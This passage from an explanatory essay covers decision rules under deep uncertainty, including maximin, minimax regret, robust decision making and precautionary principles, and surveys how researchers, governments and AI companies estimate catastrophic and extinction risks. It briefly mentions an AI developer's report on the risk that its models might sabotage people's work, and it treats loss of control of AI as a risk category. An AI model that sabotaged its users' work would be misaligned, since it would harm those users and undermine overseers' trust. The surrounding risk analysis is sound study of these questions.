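Under minimax regret, an option's regret is the gap between its payoff and the best one available in the same circumstances, and the ministry chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the microbe is harmless, a ban misses out on $100 billion. If it is harmful, allowing it without restriction leaves the ministry $400 billion worse off than a ban would. Allowing it only in sealed plants has a largest possible regret of $80 billion, the smallest of the three, so the ministry chooses that option.

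Neither maximin nor minimax regret uses the 5% probability. Maximin requires only a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst, while minimax regret also requires how good or bad each one is. Under expected value, the ministry should allow the microbe anywhere if the chance of harm is below about 11%, use sealed plants if it is between 11% and 43%, and ban the microbe if it is above 43%.

Under minimax regret, removing an option that wouldn't have been chosen can change the choice. Suppose a court prohibits unrestricted use of the microbe. The ministry wasn't going to allow that, so the ruling shouldn't matter. But the most it can now gain from a harmless microbe is $60 billion, so the largest regret from a ban falls from $100 billion to $60 billion. The largest regret from sealed plants is still $80 billion, so the ministry has to switch from sealed plants to a ban.

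Maximin and minimax regret can also differ on which option is the cautious one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives Hansson's example of a lake that seems to be dying. A chemical might save it, but the lake might also recover without treatment or die despite it, and the treated water would harm animals that drink it. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst result is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so maximin favours doing nothing. But if people do nothing and the chemical would have worked, the result is 7 points worse than if they had treated the lake. Treatment is at most 5 points worse than doing nothing, so minimax regret favours treatment. Hansson regards doing nothing as the precautionary choice, while some defenders of minimax regret think a precautionary rule should also count missed benefits.

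A more basic problem with applying maximin to existential risk is that making the worst outcome less likely doesn't count as an improvement. A laboratory with two airtight doors is safer than the same laboratory with one, even if nobody can say how much safer. But a virus could still escape from either and cause the same pandemic, so the second door makes no difference under maximin. Most proposals for making AI safer are like the second door, because they would make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out. If every policy leaves some possibility of extinction, even if only from an asteroid, then every policy has the same worst outcome and maximin can't help anyone choose between them.

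### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making takes a different approach, which is to look for a plan that does reasonably well in many futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, described the method in 2003. It has four steps:

1. List the available plans.
2. Use a computer model to see how each plan performs in hundreds or thousands of futures.
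3. Find out what the futures in which a plan fails have in common.
4. Change the plan to deal with those conditions, and test it again.

Running so many futures avoids a mistake Betz finds in the planning of Germany's electricity grid. The regulator planned for four scenarios, two of them extreme, that were supposed to cover the whole range of possibilities. But a plan that works in all four may still fail under a combination of conditions that none of them includes.

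Lempert and his colleague David Groves applied the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water east of Los Angeles, and published the results in 2010. They found that the agency's existing plan could become very expensive if rainfall fell sharply, if climate change cut imported water more than expected, or if less rain soaked into the groundwater. When the agency could adjust the plan as conditions changed, costs were high in fewer of the simulated futures. Lempert and Groves then tested a version in which the agency expanded groundwater storage and water recycling sooner, and invested in efficiency and storm-water capture if monitoring pointed to a shortage. Costs were high in even fewer futures under this version.

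A result like this is only a count of simulated futures, and nobody knows how likely each one is. If the remaining failures were the most likely futures, the new plan might have reduced the agency's real risk by much less than it reduced the number of failures. Betz finds that Volker Krey and Leon Clarke confused counts with probabilities when they reviewed 162 energy scenarios and inferred from them that some renewable sources were more likely than others to play an important role.

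The agency learned which conditions would make its plan fail, which measures would help, and what to monitor. It could then ask whether those conditions were likely enough to justify the cost of the measures, which is easier than forecasting the whole future. AI companies also make adjustable plans, such as promises to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability.

Robust decision making would be harder to apply to extinction from AI. Hydrologists understand fairly well how rain becomes groundwater, so they could build a credible model for the agency. An analyst of AI policy would have to guess how much a licensing law, for example, reduces the chance that people lose control of AI. She could vary that guess across thousands of simulated futures, but she would still have to choose its limits. The method is more promising for questions such as how quickly a regulator could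 respond to different rates of AI progress.

### When the worst case should decide

Few people would follow maximin in every situation. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, tried to specify when it makes sense. Sunstein (2024) quotes Gardiner's example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. You must choose between two options. The first will either give you $100 or get you shot, and the second will give you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the probabilities, the second is clearly better. But if you knew that the first had a 99.99999% chance of giving you the $100, you might choose it instead.

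According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gardiner would use maximin when four conditions hold:

- Nobody knows the probabilities, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees them.
- The options they would reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

The dispute over influenza research comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Fouchier's and his critics' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of about 40 million, a pandemic could kill millions of people, and laboratory infections happen. The condition about gains is the difficult one. Fouchier thought the experiments would help the world prepare for a natural pandemic. If he was right, a ban could also lead to millions of deaths, and maximin wouldn't clearly favour it. But if safer research could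 produce nearly the same benefits, maximin would be a reasonable way to decide.

A permanent ban on advanced AI meets the conditions less well. Estimates of the probability of extinction are certainly insecure and extinction is unacceptable, but many people care a great deal about the possible gains, including cures for diseases that will otherwise kill them. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets Gardiner's condition roughly as the claim that some outcomes are too bad for any gain to compensate. On that reading, no number of cures could outweigh extinction. But taken strictly, it would forbid accepting any realistic possibility of extinction for any benefit, however small the probability. A ban of a few years is easier to defend, since people would lose less by waiting.

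Gardiner claims that his principle matches our intuitions in the main cases where people want precaution. *There is no core to precaution* disputes this, using the practices of navigators as a counterexample, and argues that no single decision rule can capture precaution. That may be true, but it doesn't show that Gardiner's principle is wrong where his conditions hold.

### Risks of ruin

Taleb, Bar-Yam and three colleagues defended a stricter rule in their 2014 paper *The Precautionary Principle*. They distinguish local harm from ruin, which is harm that could spread through a whole system and destroy it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is good enough for crossing the road, because a death there doesn't threaten humanity. They also accept small-scale nuclear power, because they think an accident would do limited damage. They would ban genetically modified crops, which they fear could spread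 and damage ecosystems everywhere.

Their main argument is that nobody recovers from ruin, so repeated small risks add up. If an activity has a probability p of causing ruin each year, the chance of surviving n years is

(1 − p)^n

If an activity carries a 0.1% risk of ruin each year, the chance of survival is 37% after 1,000 years and 0.7% after 5,000. No gain from the activity can make up for this in the long run, because after ruin nobody is left to enjoy it. "The Precautionary Principle," by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, concludes that people should avoid such risks even when the estimated probability is small. The paper also argues against trusting the estimates. In a passage Sunstein quotes, it says that "a lack of observations of explicit harm does not show absence of hidden risks."

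The formula is correct, but the conclusion doesn't hold for every p. At 10^−15 a year, Kent's limit for colliders, the total risk over the next five billion years is about 1 in 200,000. The argument also fails if the risk shrinks fast enough. If it starts at 0.1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 0.2%. This matters for AI because some people hope the danger will be largely over once researchers learn to control advanced systems.

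Refusing a technology can also leave other risks of ruin in place. Suppose that existing dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and that a new technology would add 0.02% but prevent 0.05%. The yearly risk would fall to 0.07%, and by the same formula the chance of surviving 1,000 years would rise from 37% to about 50%, which would be a reason to adopt the technology.

Taleb and his co-authors can reply that the benefits of a new technology are as speculative as its dangers, whereas humanity has a long record of surviving natural risks. That record is a good reason to put the burden of proof on people who create new dangers. It also limits how large the natural risks can be, apart from the anthropic shadow. But it is much weaker evidence about the risk of nuclear war or engineered pandemics, which are also recent and which AI might either prevent or make more likely. So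 the ruin argument is a good reason to give extinction far more weight than an ordinary loss, but people still need some idea of the probabilities to apply it.

### Precaution on both sides

Versions of the precautionary principle differ a lot in strength. The Rio Declaration, from the UN's 1992 environment conference, says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments shouldn't postpone cost-effective measures because full scientific certainty is lacking. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 wanted those who propose an activity to bear the burden of proof.

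In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein objected that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, approving a new drug risks deaths from side effects, while delaying it risks the deaths of patients it would have saved. He makes a similar criticism of maximin in his 2024 article. Eliminating the worst case may be very costly, create new dangers, or give up large benefits, which he says might even include "miracles".

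This objection is convincing against a principle that forbids any activity with a possible serious harm. It is much weaker against the Rio version, which only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. The philosopher David Resnik also avoids it, because his principle calls for *reasonable* measures against plausible and serious threats. He wants the measures to be effective, cost-effective and proportionate to the threat. But a regulator would struggle to judge whether an expensive measure is proportionate without some idea of how likely the threat is.

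In *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar base precaution on modern societies' wish to avoid morally unacceptable risks. A society could presumably decide to accept higher costs than a cost-benefit analysis would recommend. That may be a good answer to people who say precaution is irrational, but it doesn't help when citizens fear opposite things, such as losing control of AI and losing the protection AI might give them against the next pandemic.

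If people may appeal to any catastrophe they can imagine, their arguments cancel out. Someone says that building an AI system might cause extinction, and an opponent replies that the same system might prevent it. In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016), Betz calls such arguments "weak and preliminary" because each covers only some of the possible effects. Defenders of precaution reply that the two stories are rarely equally well supported. Virologists can explain how a virus might escape and spread, while there may be no known mechanism by which an experiment would accidentally save the world.

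Gardiner's condition that outcomes must be realistic is meant to exclude far-fetched stories. Critics suspect that "realistic" just means "probable enough". Resnik denies this, and says a threat can be plausible because it fits established science or resembles a past event, even if we think it almost certainly won't occur. This test rules out fantasies, but it doesn't rule out well-understood events that are extremely unlikely. An asteroid could destroy Paris tomorrow, by a mechanism that scientists understand well, but the French government doesn't evacuate the city because the chance is so small. Any workable test therefore has to include likelihood, at least for dangers with a known mechanism.

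Precaution can still be useful, because screening out negligible dangers requires much less precision than a cost-benefit calculation. An official may be able to show that a danger isn't negligible without knowing whether its probability is 1% or 10%.

Some decisions also don't require a probability. One plan, such as a cheap safeguard that also prevents ordinary accidents, may be at least as good as the alternatives in every scenario. Or the best choice may be the same at both ends of a range. In Sunstein's example, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, so the government should adopt it wherever the benefits fall in that range. And when Gardiner's conditions clearly hold, people give up little by avoiding the worst case.

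In most disputes about AI, the precautions are expensive and people fear serious harm whether or not they are taken. A precautionary rule then tends to hide a judgement of probability in words such as "realistic" or "reasonable", which are harder to criticise than a number. The microbe example shows how to make that judgement explicit. A ministry that bans the microbe may believe the chance of harm is above 43%. Or it may believe the chance is only 5% and still think that avoiding a $400 billion loss is worth giving up an expected gain of $75 billion. Opponents would answer the first claim with evidence about microbes, and the second with an argument about how much risk a society should accept.

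## What researchers, governments and companies use

Beard and colleagues wrote in 2020 that credences dominate the field of existential risk, although frequencies are more common in public health. That is a fair description of researchers who publish estimates, but it is much less true of the governments and companies that have to act on the danger. Much of the argument over p(doom) still assumes that probability is the standard way to assess existential risk.

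### Ten ways to get a number

In 2013 Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel complained that nobody had estimated the risk of human extinction with a rigorous method. They compared seven methods that might do better, all of which produce a probability. One of these, evidential reasoning, resembles Dempster-Shafer theory because the assessor can leave part of the weight uncommitted before combining the evidence into an overall probability. Researchers therefore had a tool like the ones Lohn recommends thirteen years before Lohn recommended them, but according to Beard and colleagues, nobody had used it well by 2020.

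Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard. They also gave informal ratings to ten families of method:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
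| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Averages that favour better forecasters | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi studies | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
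| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The main example of a purely analytical argument is the "doomsday argument". In one version, you treat the present as a random moment in humanity's history, so there is a 2.5% chance that it falls in the last 2.5% of that history. If humans have existed for 200,000 years, this means a 2.5% chance of extinction within about 5,100 years. Another version gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century. Beard and colleagues think such arguments can at most help with choosing a prior.

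About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without reference to specific data, models or arguments. These included every source on AI, which many researchers consider the largest danger, and the estimates for AI were mostly guesses. The term "probabilistic methods" therefore covers everything from estimates based on crater counts to personal guesses.

The review can't show how common probabilities are, because Beard and colleagues collected only work that contained them. For example, they left out Baum and two colleagues' model of all the important ways a nuclear war could start, because it didn't give an overall probability. Nobody seems to have counted how many studies of existential risk don't give a probability.

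Even researchers who want a probability may need to start with a scenario. When Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that this could happen. He then asked for a fundamental reason why it couldn't, and what such a disease would have to be like. After that, they gave useful answers that agreed reasonably well, and only one still called it impossible. None would let him quote them, because they feared for their reputations.

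### Baum's reply

Baum noticed in the ratings that methods with better results tend to be harder to use, a pattern the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute summarises. The one clear exception is the weighted average, which is hard to use but rated no better than an ordinary survey. Beard and colleagues replied in *Existential Risk Assessment*. They accepted the trade-off but thought researchers could easily improve both the results and the ease of use. They had some evidence for this, since an hour of training in probability noticeably improves people's forecasts, though only of events in the near future.

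Baum's objection about severity can be written as a formula:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(the event is severe enough)

With a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from such a war is 0.1% if one war in ten would cause a catastrophe of that kind, and 0.001% if one in a thousand would. To find out which fraction is right, researchers would have to study how survivors would cope, because better estimates of the chance of war wouldn't help.

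He also doubted that making an estimate is always worth the effort. A number matters only if it could change a decision, and people who make important decisions about these risks often do so without one. They may care more about what they learn about the danger from the analysis than about the final figure. This is a good reason not to estimate everything, but it doesn't help an official who must choose between two expensive measures.

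### Models of AI misuse

Work on AI risk has become more quantitative since 2020, mainly for dangers smaller than extinction. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to describe current models and their problems. Lohn, who has recommended alternatives to probability, is also a co-author of this work on probabilistic models.

The most detailed models concern cyberattacks. In a method that Malcolm Murray and others published in 2025, analysts choose representative attacks and estimate how often criminals attempt them, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. They start with historical data and then estimate how AI would change each number. Suppose 50 groups each attempt four attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $10 million. (These numbers are invented.) The expected damage is

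50 × 4 × 0.05 × $10 million = $100 million a year

If AI increases the number of groups to 60, the attempts to five and the success rate to 8%, the expected damage more than doubles to $240 million, even though each change is modest.

To estimate such changes, the analysts give AI models hacking tests and ask experts what a particular score would mean for each input. AI models stand in for some of the experts, which saves money but means that AI is used to assess the danger from AI. A computer then repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the yearly damage.

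Jackson and others have proposed a Bayesian network that calculates the probability that AI-enabled cyberattacks exceed a level of risk set in advance. A regulator could use that level to decide when to order an audit or pause an AI model's release. Beard and colleagues had called such networks promising six years earlier, and this proposal is a step towards using them, though for cyberattacks rather than existential risk.

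Most of these models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be connected, and estimating all those connections may add more uncertainty than it removes. The models also cover only a few scenarios, so their totals may be closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. A company can use a minimum to help compare two safeguards, but not to show that a system is safe.

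Nobody has been able to check a risk model's predictions against a catastrophe, since the models are meant to help prevent one. But analysts can test some of the parts. They can, for example, give novices a hacking task, let some of them use an AI model, and compare the difference in success rates with the risk model's estimate. Nobody can test a p(doom) this way unless the forecaster divides it into steps. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models may disagree about the total damage but agree on which safeguard would prevent most of it, and that may be all a decision-maker needs.

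### Nuclear war

Hellman, who had estimated the risk of nuclear war by multiplying four factors, urged scientific bodies to estimate how often nuclear deterrence fails. His urging eventually led Congress to order a study, according to a member of the study committee writing in a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory publication. The study's task was to examine methods, so the resulting report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), contains no such estimate. The committee discussed nine methods, including game theory and probabilistic risk assessment, but found it unclear how useful a figure for the overall risk would be to policymakers, given the uncertainties. It concluded that relative risks may be more useful to them, and easier to explain, than absolute ones.

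The National Academies committee spent seven months in classified meetings for a second report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), asking which methods US agencies use. It found many analyses of narrow questions but few of the overall risk. The main exception for nuclear war is a tool at US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. Analysts there assess the risk that deterrence will fail against each nuclear-armed adversary and update their assessments daily. The commander sends the defence secretary a weekly summary, and the president received briefings on the results at least twice early in the crisis over Ukraine. The tool is qualitative, and it doesn't cover the whole risk because it leaves out accidental launches.

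The Department of Homeland Security uses probabilities to assess the risk of terrorism. Its analysts model many combinations of terrorist groups, targets and weapons, including nuclear and biological ones, and estimate how likely each is and how much harm it would do. The committee found that other agencies either didn't know about these two tools or dismissed them. So even when a government has a method for assessing the overall risk, the method may have little influence on decisions.

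The second factor in Baum's formula is also missing. The Defense Department's models of nuclear explosions mainly cover blast and other immediate effects that matter to the military. They leave out nuclear winter and the breakdown of societies, which would largely determine whether a nuclear war became an existential catastrophe.

### Six dangers in one report

The 2022 Act that required expert estimates of existential risk over thirty years led the US government to commission a report from RAND. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, gave likelihoods only where they thought it feasible. (This is Anu Narayanan, not the Narayanan who wrote with Kapoor.) Their summary mixes numbers with words:

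| Danger | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | One every 10 million years or so | Craters and telescopes |
| Supervolcano | One eruption every 15,000 years or so | Good evidence that they happen, but incomplete records |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century, depending on the estimate | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
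| Pandemic | No number | Good for natural pandemics, little for laboratory accidents or engineered viruses |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Very little |

Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not focusing on probabilities. For several of the dangers, they would have little confidence in a probability from any source, including structured expert elicitation. The evidence also differs so much between dangers that comparing them mainly by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal". They prefer to describe how each disaster would unfold, because this shows where people could intervene. For instance, a severe solar storm could knock out electricity grids. Governments could protect the equipment, stockpile food, or store spare transformers, which take a long time to make.

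The first reason is convincing for AI. The second is weaker, because a report can give both a probability and a description of the evidence, as this one does for supervolcanoes. Without likelihoods, it is hard to set priorities. Willis and colleagues chart the dangers by how far the harm would spread and how good the evidence is. They recommend making plans where the evidence is adequate, and doing research to reduce the uncertainty. But the chart leaves out likelihood, so a reader can't see from it that asteroids large enough to devastate the world arrive only once in ten million years.

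### Bands, words and thresholds in regulation

For the UK's National Risk Register, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario for each danger and place it in one of five bands for likelihood and one of five for impact. In the 2023 edition, the likelihood bands ran from below 0.2% to above 25%, and officials put a pandemic at 5 to 25% over five years, with the highest impact. These bands work well for comparing floods with power cuts but are too coarse for existential risk. The lowest likelihood band includes both one in a thousand and one in a billion, and the highest band for deaths starts at about a thousand, so an event that killed everyone in Britain would get the same impact rating as one that killed 2,000 people.

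The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, 2025). Companies that sign the code agree to develop scenarios and to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may express these estimates as numbers, bands or words such as "unlikely". The code requires "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues note that it doesn't define them and that experts don't agree on what they are.

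California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets numerical thresholds for harm but not for likelihood. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, but they don't have to say how probable that risk is.

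AI companies also base their policies mainly on capabilities. In 2024, 16 developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, and companies have since published frameworks listing the abilities that would require stronger security or a pause in a model's release. Jackson and colleagues describe the thresholds as largely qualitative. A typical one is whether a model would give "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Companies also write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, which usually don't include a probability. Risk reports can be similarly vague. In a 2025 report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, Anthropic called the risk very low but not completely negligible, which could mean 1% or one in a million.

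Capability thresholds are practical because a company can test today whether a model can do something, and can't measure the probability of a catastrophe. However, the risk also depends on who can use the model. Suppose two companies have models that are equally good at designing viruses. One gives access to a thousand vetted scientists, and the other lets anyone download its model. Both models cross the same threshold, but the second is much more dangerous. Whoever sets a threshold also has to judge how likely harm would be above and below it, so the framework still depends on an unwritten estimate.

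### Famous people's estimates

Beard and colleagues observe that the media and policymakers often welcome a single person's estimate, especially a celebrity's or a well-known academic's. People seem to accept such an estimate more readily than one that combines many experts' judgements. They can also easily forget why it was made. In his 2006 review of climate economics for the British government, Nicholas Stern assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which comes to 9.5% over a century. He needed a value for a formula that determines how much weight to give future generations, but others have since cited his figure as an estimate of extinction risk.

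In 2026 the same thing was happening with AI. Axios's list of estimates shows readers roughly how worried Musk, Amodei and Yampolskiy are, though the three may have meant different outcomes. Lohn cited such best guesses as a reason to ask experts for more than a probability. These estimates may be effective for getting attention, but they have little in common with the models and tests that regulators and companies use.

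### What probabilities are good for

The best argument for probabilities is that they help with several practical tasks, such as ranking dangers, and that the alternatives do some of these tasks badly. An official can rank a danger with a 1 to 10% chance above an equally harmful one with a chance of at most one in a million, without making either estimate more precise. So ranges and bands are good enough for ranking, provided they don't overlap. Scenarios alone aren't enough, and neither are capability thresholds, which can't be used to compare the risk from AI with the risk from asteroids.

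Weighing one risk against another is harder without precise probabilities. Publishing a virus's genome might help vaccine developers but also terrorists. Scenarios can describe both effects, but an official still has to judge whether the vaccines would save more lives than the attacks would take. If she has only wide ranges for those numbers, she may not be able to tell.

Researchers can sometimes compare two risks without knowing the size of either, because the unknown factor is the same for both. Suppose two laboratories want to do the same influenza experiment, and the first has three times as many accidental infections as the second. If infections are equally likely to spread from either, the first laboratory's risk of starting a pandemic is three times as high, whether one infection in ten would spread or one in a thousand. This helps explain why the National Academies' committee favoured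 relative risks. But the comparison only shows which laboratory is safer, and the government may still need an absolute estimate to decide whether anyone should do the experiment.

Probabilities also make it easier to combine evidence. A model of AI misuse can combine test scores, past attacks and experts' judgements, because all of them affect the same few numbers. Belief functions can combine evidence too, but the answer may depend heavily on which rule is used to combine it, as with Lohn's two experts. People who write scenarios can list the evidence for each step, but they have no standard way to combine it.

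Numbers also help expose disagreement. Lipsitch and Inglesby could trace the gap between their estimate and Fouchier's to particular inputs because both sides had written them down. If they had all called the risk "low", nobody would have known that they disagreed by a factor of 40 million. The alternatives can reveal other differences. Asking for Belief and Plausibility can show that two people who both say 20% have very different amounts of evidence. Discussing scenarios can show that they disagree about how a disaster would happen, as it did for Manheim's experts.

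Finally, people can score a probability and learn from their mistakes. That is harder with a range, and someone who always answers "0 to 100%" can never be wrong. Scenarios and thresholds allow some learning. Planners can notice when a disaster wasn't on their list, and a company that expects its next model to stay below a threshold will soon find out whether it was right. For extinction itself, a single probability has almost none of this advantage. If humanity survives the century, that will favour a forecaster who gave extinction a 1% chance over one who gave it 10% by a factor of only 1.1, because they gave survival 99% and 90%.
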